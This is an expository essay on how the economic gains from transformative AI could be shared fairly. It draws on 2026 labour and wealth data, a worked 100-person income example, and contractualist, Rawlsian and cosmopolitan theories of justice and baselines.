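# Sharing the benefits of transformative AI on terms every affected group could accept

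## What is being shared and what it means to justify it to everyone

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, in the strongest case by doing nearly all paid work. It would probably make the world much richer, but the technology itself does not determine who gets the gains. A few owners could take most of them while other people lose work, bargaining power or safety. Benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of income from AI, ownership of it or access to it to people who would not get these through the market.

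Two related schools in moral and political philosophy hold that a way of dividing the gains from transformative AI is fair only if its defenders can justify it to each person it affects. Contractualism holds that principles are right when no one affected could reasonably reject them. Public justification requires that enforced laws and institutional rules rest on reasons each person subject to them can accept. On either view, a large total gain is not enough to make the division fair. Someone who ends up poorer can ask why, and she may not have to accept the answer that other people gained more than she lost.

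### Income, ownership, access and power

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, a system could qualify in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could be a surveillance system or weapon powerful enough to drive the transition by itself, in which case the labour market might hardly change and the main effect would be on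 who can coerce whom.

Economists tend to use a stricter definition. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reserve the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can, so that its full use would automate all human labour. They say this has not happened yet. The choice of definition matters for fairness because many people might still earn a living under Karnofsky's, while under the stricter one wages would no longer be people's main source of income and something else would have to replace them.

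Income, ownership, access and power can all be shared. Income is the yearly flow of money, or of what money buys. Ownership is a claim on the assets that produce this flow, such as data centres, robots and shares in AI companies. Access means being able to use the systems on terms one can afford. Power is a say over what the systems do, who may use them and whether anyone builds them. A person can have one of these without the others. A chatbot subscriber has access but owns nothing. A pension saver may own a sliver of an AI company without any influence over it, and a person who lives on a monthly government payment has income that somebody else can stop. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists income distribution and decision-making power as separate problems among its nine "Grand Challenges".

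Ownership deserves a closer look, because a small piece of algebra explains why economists worry about it. Growiec and his co-authors write total output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Here K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and machine thinking into one input. Each factor earns a share of national income, written π, and the shares add up to one. Leaving out constants, a person's economic position relative to the average is then

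ln y = π_K ln k + π_H ln h + π_AI ln ai,

where k, h and ai are that person's holdings of each factor relative to the average. Skills (h) vary only moderately, since everybody has exactly one brain. Capital varies far more, because people can pile it up without limit and leave it to their children, and ownership of AI services varies most of all. The American figures they cite give a sense of the distances. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, income before redistribution stands at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of public stock above 0.9.

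If AI replaces human work, the weight π_H shrinks and the weights on capital and AI grow. Inequality then rises even if no one acquires a larger fraction of anything, because people who already own more of the assets whose weights grow gain the most. In the limiting case, with AI that serves human aims, Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to be the scarce factor and its share of all income to approach one. They conclude that only policies aimed at who owns the hardware, or at the income from it, would do much to reduce inequality. Their framework deliberately leaves preferences and market structure open, so it gives the direction of the change but not its timing or size.

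Power is harder to put in an equation. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises an argument by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig that AI could make central planning more efficient than decentralised markets by gathering knowledge that used to be available only locally. If so, control of the AI systems becomes the central question of political economy. Some of this power is already in use. Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points to systems that help decide who gets a loan, public housing, welfare support or bail.

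### Who has gained and who has lost by the end of 2026

Owners have done very well. UBS (2026), the Swiss bank, counted 3,302 billionaires with a combined $19.7 trillion, nearly 25% more than a year before. Of these, it identified 440 who commit large amounts of money and time to ambitious, highly uncertain ventures. They hold $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of it. But billionaire wealth grew 22% to 26% in every region UBS covers, including regions with few leading AI companies, so the total is a poor measure of what AI alone has done. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) makes a longer comparison. Federal Reserve data show that the wealth of the top 0.1% of Americans has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%. These figures are also a poor measure of AI's effect, because the period starts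 three years before ChatGPT.

The record for workers is mixed and easy to overstate. Employers in the United States announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But the cuts that employers attributed to AI rose 160% from a year earlier to 142,393, or 21% of the total, according to Challenger figures carried by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's share was 28% in November alone, and the unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The job-cut figures count announcements and rely on the reasons employers give, and employers may cite AI because it sounds better to shareholders than weak sales.

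The strongest sign of loss is among people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment by age and occupation using payroll records from the American firm ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no economy-wide displacement.

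Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to know whether AI caused the gap. It shrinks once they account for education, part of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) adds that in Denmark the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged the use of AI, and that similar relative declines appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. It still seems fair to see AI as a partial cause, because the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Whatever the cause, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that the change comes mostly through slower hiring, so a sharing scheme that compensated only people who lost their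 jobs would miss those who were never hired.

Income statistics barely record what users have gained, because official measures of output handle free digital services badly. The available figures count users instead. Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1%, and the United States 21st, at 31.3%. A country can therefore lead the industry without leading in use, or lead in use without leading the industry, which is one more reason to treat access and ownership separately. The estimate comes from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for market share and internet access. It counts anyone who used such a product in the period, so it does not distinguish a person who asked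 one question from a person whose whole job now depends on the tools.

People in countries without an AI industry have gained the least so far. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts AI use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap is growing. These countries may face worse than slow adoption. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton in which workers in AI-importing countries suffer a "double harm": they lose jobs to AI, and their remaining income buys less because foreign suppliers with market power charge high prices for AI. In that model, even AI that raises productivity can leave the importing country worse off, because profits on foreign-owned AI leave the country and are hard for its government to tax. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

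### An economy of 100 people

This example uses an invented world of 100 people because real figures mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, share prices and everything else that changed in the same years. One person owns the AI systems, nine are workers whose jobs the systems take over, ten are other residents of the same country, and 80 live abroad in places without an AI industry. Each group's yearly income per head, in thousands of dollars, depends on which of six arrangements is in force.

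| Arrangement | Owner (1) | Displaced workers (9) | Other residents (10) | People abroad (80) | Total | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 1,850 | (for comparison) |
| Market | 2,000 | 30 | 70 | 9 | 3,690 | Greatest total |
| Compensation | 1,650 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 3,600 | No one loses |
| National priority | 790 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 3,300 | Difference principle within the country |
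| Global priority | 300 | 60 | 60 | 19.5 | 3,000 | Difference principle worldwide |
| Equal shares | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1,500 | Strict equality |

The totals fall as redistribution increases because the example assumes that redistribution reduces output. Moving from the market to compensation, for instance, takes 350 from the owner and gives everyone else a combined 260, because output falls by 90. The example does not show how large such losses would really be, which depends on incentives.

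Under the market, total income almost exactly doubles compared with no advanced AI, but 89 of the 100 people end up poorer. The owner's share of total income rises from about 5% to 54%. Judged only by total income, this row is still the best choice.

Compensation brings the displaced workers and the people abroad back to where they would have been without AI. Its principle is that no one loses, but national and global priority also leave no one below the no-AI income. The principle therefore selects compensation only if we also choose the arrangement with the largest total among those that pass. The result also depends on using the no-AI row as the baseline, the situation against which people judge whether they gain or lose from a proposed distribution. Mutual advantage is a stricter condition, which requires everyone to do better than at the baseline. Compensation fails it because 89 people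 only break even, and with this baseline only global priority satisfies it.

The two "priority" rows apply the difference principle of the American philosopher John Rawls, which holds that inequalities in income and wealth must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Under national priority, the worst-off of the 20 residents gets 90, more than under any other arrangement. Under global priority, the worst-off of all 100 people gets 19.5, which is also the highest minimum for that group. Rawls meant the principle for the institutions of a single society, and later writers extended it to the world. He also ranked it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a country could distribute income as the principle requires and still fail his theory as a whole.

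Everyone, including the people abroad, has less under equal shares than under global priority. The table includes equal shares because some people value equality for its own sake and because the comparison shows how much they would have to be willing to give up for it.

All of the figures are income. Under national priority, the displaced workers get 90 a year, but the owner may still hold the machines that generate this income and so have considerable influence over whether it continues.

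### Three forms of the test

The best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of general principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A person reasonably rejects a principle when their reason against it outweighs every other person's reason against the alternatives. An objection is one person's reason against a principle, based on what the principle does to someone in that person's position. A displaced worker objects to the market because she loses 20 of her 50. The owner objects to compensation because he loses 350 of his 2,000. Scanlon's test compares such objections person by person, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh them.

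Rawls's criterion of reciprocity requires people who propose terms to think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal persons, not because they are weak or deceived. His fullest statement of it, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), concerns fellow citizens who use the power of the state over one another. By this criterion, an owner who defends the market row must honestly think it reasonable for a displaced worker, as an equal, to accept 30, and not just because the worker needs to pay rent. Gabriel applies the idea to AI, arguing that when a system shapes important public institutions, the private goals of the organisation that deploys it are not a sufficient justification, and the organisation must also offer a public rationale.

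The German philosopher Rainer Forst asks for reasons that no one can reject reciprocally and generally. He uses reciprocity in a slightly different sense from Rawls. It means that no one may make a claim that she denies to others, or presume to speak for other people's "true" interests. An owner violates reciprocity if he wants compensation for a new tax on his machines but sees no case for compensating the workers they replaced. Generality means that everyone relevantly affected must be able to share the reasons. Forst thinks this standard gives each person a qualified veto and makes power the first question of justice, ahead of the division of goods. He would ask who decides how the economy produces its wealth, and would not be satisfied by a generous payment to people who had no part in deciding.

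### Why acceptable terms differ from accepted ones

All three philosophers ask what people could accept, or could not reasonably refuse, rather than what they actually agree to. Suppose that under the market the owner offers each displaced worker an income of 31 in return for dropping all further claims. A worker may well sign, because she would otherwise get 30, but her signature is evidence of how few options she has. Gabriel, following Rawls, argues that unchecked market forces would probably leave some people so badly off that they could no longer give meaningful consent and would have to take whatever the rich and powerful offered. Terms can also be justifiable without everyone's consent. The owner prefers the market to every other row and might refuse them all, but preferring 2,000 to 1,650 is not by itself a reason that outweighs everyone else's. Small children and people not yet born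 cannot consent to any terms.

Bargaining has a related defect. What people get from a bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the market would carry on, the owner would keep 2,000 and have no motive to agree to anything else in the table. If the other 99 could block the technology, the owner would get only 100 without a deal, and even global priority would triple that to 300. The people, their needs and the machines are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the 99 can block the technology in one of them. On a contractualist view, that ability is not in itself a reason for anyone to have more.

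Majority support fails in another way, because a majority can win without answering the minority's objection. If the 20 residents vote between the market and no advanced AI, the owner and the ten other residents who gain from the market can outvote the nine displaced workers, who lose two-fifths of their income. If all 100 people vote, the market is defeated, because 89 of them lose from it. The result changes only because different people are entitled to vote.

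## Who is owed a justification

To test whether terms are acceptable to everyone, we have to decide who counts as "everyone", and in the economy of 100 people that choice determines the result. If only the 20 residents count, global priority has no supporters. Displaced workers get 60 under it, compared with 90 under national priority, and all the other residents, including the owner, also do worse. If all 100 people count, each of the 80 abroad can object to national priority, because it leaves them with 10 when they could have 19.5. In the move from national to global priority, the residents lose 1,060 in total and the people abroad gain 760, with the difference of 300 being lost output.

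The test of whether everyone could accept the terms cannot determine who is owed a justification. If only residents decide whether foreigners count, foreigners cannot object to being excluded, and if foreigners help decide, they already count. That question therefore needs a separate argument, and versions of the test differ on the answer. Scanlon's covers everyone affected, while Rawls's covers only fellow citizens.

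### The case for fellow citizens

Rawls explained in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) why he confined the difference principle to a single state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) sets out his reasoning. Rawls imagines representatives of whole peoples choosing rules for their dealings with one another without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They choose eight principles, including keeping treaties, honouring human rights and helping societies whose circumstances prevent a decent political order. They choose nothing like the difference principle, because each people already has enough to run a decent society and Rawls thought it would ask for no more.

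Rawls's duty to help ends once the people abroad can sustain decent institutions. If they needed 12 each to do so, the rich country would have to ensure they got 160 more in total than under national priority, and could then keep every further gain from AI. This example makes the duty look more financial than it is, because Rawls expected advice and help with institutions to matter more than money.

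Rawls believed that a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on its own decisions about saving, education and population. He thought that making one people compensate another for such decisions would show them too little respect. But he also gave full standing to some undemocratic societies, so a person could be poor because of policies she had no part in choosing. AI weakens the argument further, since in the example the market takes the people abroad from 10 to 9 even though their saving, schools and politics haven't changed.

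Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, based the limit on coercion instead. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and treats them as joint authors of those laws, so it must justify to each of them the inequalities that the laws produce. No authority has this relation to the whole world. Nagel accepted humanitarian duties to prevent starvation and murder abroad, but he thought that justice gives foreigners no claim to a narrower economic gap. On his view, the displaced worker has a special complaint. She lives under property and tax laws that let the owner keep 2,000, the police would stop her if she tried to take any of it, and the state expects her, but not the people abroad, to regard these laws as partly her own.

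But states do coerce foreigners, above all by keeping them out. Abizadeh (2007) makes this objection in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, quoting Nagel's answer about immigration rules: "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required." Abizadeh calls the implication perverse, because a tyrant could then escape the demands of justice by dropping any pretence of ruling on his subjects' behalf. Nagel had tried to prevent this by broadening the idea of ruling in someone's name to include colonial rule, arguing that colonial governments expected their subjects to uphold the laws and meant to serve their interests. But however broad the idea, it will not cover all naked coercion, and the victims it leaves out seem to need a justification more than anyone. The objection succeeds against Nagel's reason for excluding foreigners, but it does not show that they have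 a claim to the same share as citizens.

### The cosmopolitan reply

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own theory to argue against his conclusion. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their place in society, so that no one could favour her own class or talents. Pogge argued that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", as much a matter of luck as race or social class. Beitz argued that trade and investment already make the world a single scheme of cooperation, so the veil should hide nationality too. Someone who could be any of the 100 people has an 80% chance of living abroad, and Rawls's reasoning would lead her to choose the arrangement with the highest minimum, which is global priority.

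Brian Barry doubted that trade is enough to make people partners in a common enterprise, pointing out that nobody would say this of the prehistoric peoples who exchanged pottery and weapons. Simon Caney avoids the difficulty by dropping the requirement of cooperation. He imagines two economies, one prosperous and one very poor, that know of each other but have no contact. A person in one has the same abilities and needs as a person in the other and works equally hard, yet one has far more. Caney can find no ground on which the richer person is entitled to more. Kok-Chor Tan puts the conclusion in contractualist terms, arguing that some people can reasonably reject a global order that turns such arbitrary facts into personal advantages.

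Critics of Caney's view imagine Atlantis rising from the sea into a perfectly just world. Its inhabitants own diamonds that make them richer than most other people. On his view, the world is now unjust, and the Atlanteans must share. Many philosophers find this hard to believe because they think equality matters only between people who stand in some relation to one another.

Neither story is much of a guide to AI, because both exclude contact, whereas AI built in one country changes wages and prices in others. The people abroad in the example can object to losing a tenth of their income under the market, without having to claim a stranger's diamonds. But that complaint only supports restoring them to 10, and they need Beitz's or Caney's argument to claim more.

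Some of Rawls's followers still reply that distributive justice needs shared institutions, that the world has none of the right kind, and that people therefore owe such justice only to fellow citizens. Abizadeh thinks "needs" is ambiguous here. Institutions might be a precondition of the duty, as a promise is a precondition of the duty to keep it, or a means of carrying it out, as a court is for a fair trial. Rawls concentrated on institutions mainly because he thought many separate deals, each of them fair, can add up to an unfair result that only institutions can correct. On that reasoning, institutions are a means, and their absence is a reason to build them. This argument is especially relevant to AI because even rich countries have yet to build most of the institutions that would share its gains at home.

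Abizadeh also notes that tying justice to cooperation would exclude people who cannot contribute to production. Rawls conceded that a theory of justice must not exclude people with severe disabilities in this way, and was unsure whether his own could avoid doing so. If AI came to do nearly all paid work, displaced workers might be excluded for the same reason. Defenders of national priority therefore have their own reason not to make membership depend on economic cooperation.

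### Between equality and charity

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel's *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006) ("No justice outside the state?") argues for duties across borders that go beyond charity but fall short of full equality. Its main example is the World Trade Organization, which sets rules for international trade. A government may formally leave, but its country would lose so much access to world markets that "opting out is not a real option". Cohen and Sabel conclude that the organisation in effect makes rules for ordinary citizens, not just for governments. The rule-makers therefore have a duty of what Cohen and Sabel call inclusion, which means giving weight to the interests of everyone the rules bind. This duty does not require equal shares, and citizens of the same state still owe one another more.

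Suppose that trade rules obliged governments abroad to enforce the owner's patents and licences. Inclusion would then give the 80 people a complaint against the market, which makes them poorer under rules they had no real chance to refuse. It would not determine whether 10, 12 or 19.5 is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether a principle of fair shares is needed here, since the obvious remedy for a trade rule that coerces poor countries is to stop enforcing it. That remedy suits some trade rules but works poorly for AI, because cancelling a patent would not give a country data centres or electricity.

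Philosophers on all sides of this dispute accept that rich countries must not leave people abroad to starve. They disagree about whether people abroad have any claim to the gains from AI beyond what they need to avoid starvation.

### A claim for everyone to benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the people and companies that control technology have duties to people throughout the world. Those companies would include Gabriel's own employer, Google DeepMind. His earlier essay on AI and justice applied Rawls's principles within a single society. The new paper opens with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies the forceps could have saved died. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the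 three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the design without paying royalties.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformational and beneficial. They define material benefits as goods or services that a person can actually use, not just theoretical opportunities. They treat having a say in how the technology is governed as a separate matter. One of their arguments appeals to humanity's shared stock of knowledge. They also offer four others and admit a limit to each.

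Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first argue that human rights include rights to essentials such as food, health care and education. If a technology is necessary for providing these, or is the best feasible way to do so, people who lack them have a claim to it. States have the first duty to respond, but when they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, including technology companies. People can claim more as technology improves, because a minimally decent life then includes more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary in this sense for most purposes, and that the argument gives people no further claim once their basic rights are secure. In practice, people abroad can therefore claim about as much under this argument as under Rawls's duty of assistance, though they claim it as individuals and not through their governments.

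Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such cap. Its most demanding form requires everyone to bring about the best overall result, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that too many people reject this for it to serve as common ground. They instead use a weaker principle, that people who can achieve something extraordinarily good with only a minor sacrifice ought to do it. In the example, this principle clearly supports a small transfer, since giving each person abroad one more unit of income would take 80 from an owner who has 2,000 under the market. It gives much weaker support to global priority, which, compared with national priority, leaves the owner with 490 less and each displaced worker with 60 instead of 90.

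Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost of sharing should be judged relative to the gains, which could be vast, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. The reply has another weakness for contractualists. The total gains would be vast largely because so many people would receive them, and adding them up to outweigh one person's loss is the aggregation that Scanlon's person-by-person comparison was meant to avoid.

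The argument from circumstances of birth starts from the fact that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Its premises are that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that people with good luck should help to correct this. The resulting claims are universal and uncapped, and they do not depend on any theory of why poor countries are poor. But many people who agree that the situation is unfair deny that unfairness alone gives anyone a duty to correct it, particularly one that a government could enforce. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that defenders of the argument may simply have to hold to their position at this point. They give a practical reason why the remedy should be technology and not money: rich countries are not making transfers on the necessary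 scale, so the duty passes to those who can do something else.

The last of the four arguments concerns global economic institutions and takes up the work of Beitz, Cohen and Sabel. The world economy involves large-scale cooperation and international rules backed by sanctions, and it affects people's lives in ways they did not choose. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that an economy in which 650 million people go hungry is unjust even by undemanding accounts of global justice, and they partly blame trade rules that protect industries in rich countries. Those who profit from an unjust system, or have the power to correct it, share the duty to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that wealthy nations bear this duty before technology companies do. The argument also depends on empirical claims that the argument from birth does not need. Critics of Pogge, who made a similar charge against global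 institutions, reply that geography and domestic politics also explain poverty, and that poor countries may be better off for their contact with rich ones.

### How large a share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that "something significant is owed to all". Measured against the no-AI row, this requirement already excludes the market, compensation and national priority, because only global priority and equal shares materially raise the income of the people abroad. A seventh arrangement that gave them an income of 13 might also pass, but the paper provides no way to tell whether 11 would be enough.

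Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave open how much benefit people are owed. They write that it depends on matters such as how severe people's needs are, how much the technology can deliver, who contributed to it and whether governments are doing their part, but they do not say how to weigh these factors against each other. They are also neutral about how the benefits are shared, so ordinary sales can count where price does not keep people from using the product. An AI company could therefore argue that a free chatbot already gives billions of people something significant. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will be enough, because many countries lack the infrastructure, but they do not specify how useful the chatbot would have to be.

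Because the claim leaves the amount open, many people could accept it and still disagree about everything in the table. For example, the owner could offer 11, and a displaced worker could object to global priority, under which she pays 30 towards what the people abroad receive. The claim does rule out an exclusive right to the benefits, since everyone must get something significant even if inventors and investors get much more.

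### The person who rejects every argument

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe their arguments as "forming an overlapping consensus", a phrase Rawls used for people of different faiths and philosophies supporting the same political principles for their own reasons. But arguments can support the same conclusion without people agreeing on it, and a consensus requires each person to accept at least one of the arguments.

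Having five arguments for the same conclusion helps someone who is unsure of each one. If she gives each a 30% chance of being sound, and if they are independent and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both conditions are doubtful, because several of the arguments share the premise that being able to help can create a duty to help, and the argument from human rights doesn't extend as far as the others. For someone who gives each argument no chance, the chance that at least one is sound is zero, however many there are.

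Libertarians agree with cosmopolitans that justice crosses borders, but by justice they mean respect for property, according to an article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication. A libertarian owner might say that human rights forbid harm but do not require help, that generosity is optional, and that bad luck creates no debts. He might add that he has paid his suppliers for what he used, and that if governments have robbed the poor, those governments should pay them back.

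Under Scanlon's test, his refusal alone does not settle the matter. His right to exclude others from the machines is a rule that the other 99 people have to obey, so he owes them a justification too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that it is hard to explain how one person's inventing something could oblige everyone else to keep away from it. He cannot explain it by saying that the machines are his, since that is the point in dispute. This is a good reply to a claim of exclusive benefit, but it does not establish how much he must share.

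Public justification is harder to satisfy if it requires a reason that the owner himself accepts. Some libertarians appeal to more than property rights. Loren Lomasky and Fernando Tesón predict that protecting individual property everywhere would greatly reduce poverty. An owner who is a libertarian because of this prediction would have grounds to reconsider if AI made it false, as in the example, where 89 people end up poorer even though the market violates no one's property rights. An owner who cares only about the rights themselves would have no such grounds. He might still agree that inventors ought to share while denying that a government may force them to, which was Robert Nozick's position on many duties of fairness. The five arguments therefore support voluntary commitments by AI companies better than they support a global tax, which would need a further argument addressed to the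 people who would pay it.

### Future people and AI systems

Contractualists can consider objections from people not yet born, because an objection belongs to a position that someone will occupy, and others can state it on that person's behalf. Whoever is alive in 2100 will have reason to object to an economy in which a few families inherited all the machines. Comparing yearly incomes doesn't reveal this problem, because two schemes that pay everyone the same amount this year can leave the next generation with very different patterns of ownership. Under Rawls's "just savings" principle, people who do not know which generation they belong to choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

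A large economic change affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Someone who exists only because of a policy cannot easily complain that it made her worse off. Contractualists can answer that she objects to the conditions she has to live in, whoever she turns out to be, but this answer is more convincing when she faces severe deprivation than when she gets a smaller share of a very large fortune.

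In 2009, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offered a contractarian argument for including AI systems among those owed a justification. It rests on their cooperation with humans, whereas most arguments for including animals or machines rest on traits such as the ability to suffer or reason. In the contract tradition, questions of justice arise among participants in a scheme of cooperation. He argues that human society depends on animals and may come to depend on artificial agents, so both belong within the scheme to the extent that they cooperate with people, whether or not they are conscious. He replies to the objection that machines never agreed to take part by saying that infants didn't either, and that the social contract is hypothetical for everyone. He also suggests that a version of the difference principle might one day apply to technology.

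An advantage of the argument is that people can observe cooperation but not consciousness. But it does not explain what a machine's objection would be. The displaced worker objects because her life goes worse on 30 than on 50. An AI system may contribute more than she ever did, but if nothing can go well or badly for it, it has no grounds to object to any division of income. If an AI system had interests of its own, its claim would rest on those interests as well as on its work.

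## The baseline for measuring gains and losses

The claim that "everyone benefits" has no definite meaning until the person making it names a baseline, because anyone who can demand a justification has to compare the proposed terms with something. For example, a displaced worker gets 60 under global priority. That is 10 more than she would have without advanced AI, 30 more than under the market and 45 more than under equal shares, but 30 less than under national priority.

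| Baseline | No one is worse off under | Everyone is better off under |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | Compensation, national priority, global priority | Global priority |
| Equal shares | Global priority | Global priority |
| Market | None of the others | None of the others |

Compensation and national priority are acceptable if the baseline is no advanced AI, but not if it is equal shares, because they leave people abroad with 10 instead of 15. If the baseline is the market, the owner's losses rule out every alternative. Compensation, for example, would leave the other 99 people at least as well off but the owner 350 worse off. The owner can correctly call compensation a loss while the displaced worker correctly calls it breaking even, because they are using different baselines.

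### Reasons for each baseline

Rawls argued for equal division as the starting point. If citizens are free and equal partners in cooperation, none of them has a claim to a larger share before they agree on the rules, so any inequality needs a reason. He rejected starting from existing holdings because they partly reflect luck. As Michael Otsuka discusses in *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation among Equals* (Otsuka, 2023), Rawls conceded that if a very unequal society became just, people "owning large properties" could lose "greatly".

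Equal division can be a low baseline. In the example, equal pay removes so much of the incentive to produce that total income falls to 1,500, less than without advanced AI. A worker whose income has dropped from 50 to 30 still has twice the 15 she would get under equal shares. Robert Nozick objected more fundamentally that goods belong from the start to the people who made them, so there is no common pile to divide.

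Nozick's own baseline came from John Locke, who thought that people could acquire unowned land by working it if they left "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick weakened this proviso to require only that taking ownership of something not leave other people worse off than if it had remained free for all to use. In one of his examples, which resembles AI, a researcher makes a new drug from ingredients that anyone can still obtain, and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick thought this wronged no one, because without the researcher the patients would have had no drug at all. Similar reasoning makes "no advanced AI" an attractive baseline. Under it, an owner who leaves nobody worse off than before may keep his gains, and one who harms people must at least make up their losses.

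But Nozick's proviso protects displaced workers less than that baseline does, because he did not count losses from competition. If you acquire materials, make what your neighbour sells and win her customers, you leave her poorer without violating the proviso. The owner could say that he has merely outcompeted the workers, who are still free to sell their labour to anyone who wants it.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) has a different version, which forbids anyone to improve their own position through dealings that leave others worse off than they would have been without that person. This seems to protect the worker's 50, but it is unclear whose absence we should imagine. If a rival company would have launched the same system a few months later, she would soon be on 30 even without this owner. She has a complaint only if we imagine all the AI companies absent together, and a rule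 about how individuals treat one another does not clearly allow that.

Another possible baseline is what people have now or can expect if nobody changes the rules. People borrow, train and retire based on what they expect, and disrupting those expectations does real harm. The American economist James Buchanan also argued on practical grounds that reform has to start from where people are, because those who are doing well will refuse any proposal that offers them nothing.

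With AI, this baseline moves. Before the machines are in use, the displaced worker has 50 and the owner has 100. A few years later, she has 30 and he has 2,000. A tax that would once have shared a new gain now takes income he has come to rely on. The people who profit from the change therefore have a reason to delay any agreement until after the change. Using the market as the baseline also assumes that the market is a neutral default, which many people dispute.

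### From equal division to the difference principle

Rawls made his last full attempt to derive the difference principle from a baseline in his 2001 restatement of his theory. He simplifies society to two groups, the more and the less advantaged, and considers each group's expected lifetime income and wealth. He then graphs the prospects of the more advantaged on the horizontal axis and those of the less advantaged on the vertical axis.

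The curve on this graph begins at equal division. As society allows larger differences in pay, people have more reason to train for difficult jobs and take on responsibility. Output grows and both groups gain, so the curve rises to the right until it peaks at D. Beyond D, greater inequality still enriches the more advantaged but leaves the less advantaged with less, so the curve slopes downwards. It ends at what Rawls calls the feudal point, where the more advantaged have as much as they can get.

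The economy of 100 people has roughly this shape if we put its arrangements in order of the owner's income.

| | Equal shares | Global priority | National priority | Compensation | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 15 | 300 | 790 | 1,650 | 2,000 |
| Worst-off residents | 15 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| People abroad | 15 | 19.5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

D is national priority if only residents count and global priority if everyone counts. The match with Rawls's curve is loose, because he varies only pay and taxes within one society, whereas global priority also sends money abroad.

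Rawls imagines people choosing principles on behalf of free and equal citizens. They start from equal shares because none of them has grounds to ask for more. Refusing an inequality that improves everyone's prospects would be irrational, so they accept each step up the curve as far as D. They stop at D because any further step would take from the less advantaged to give to people who already have more. Rawls calls the curve beyond D the "conflict segment". He argues that D is the only point where the better off gain nothing at the expense of the worse off, and in this sense he calls the difference principle a principle of reciprocity.

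He also notes that D is the efficient point nearest to equality. A point is efficient if no one can gain without someone else losing. All the points from D to the feudal point are efficient, so efficiency alone cannot explain why society should choose D.

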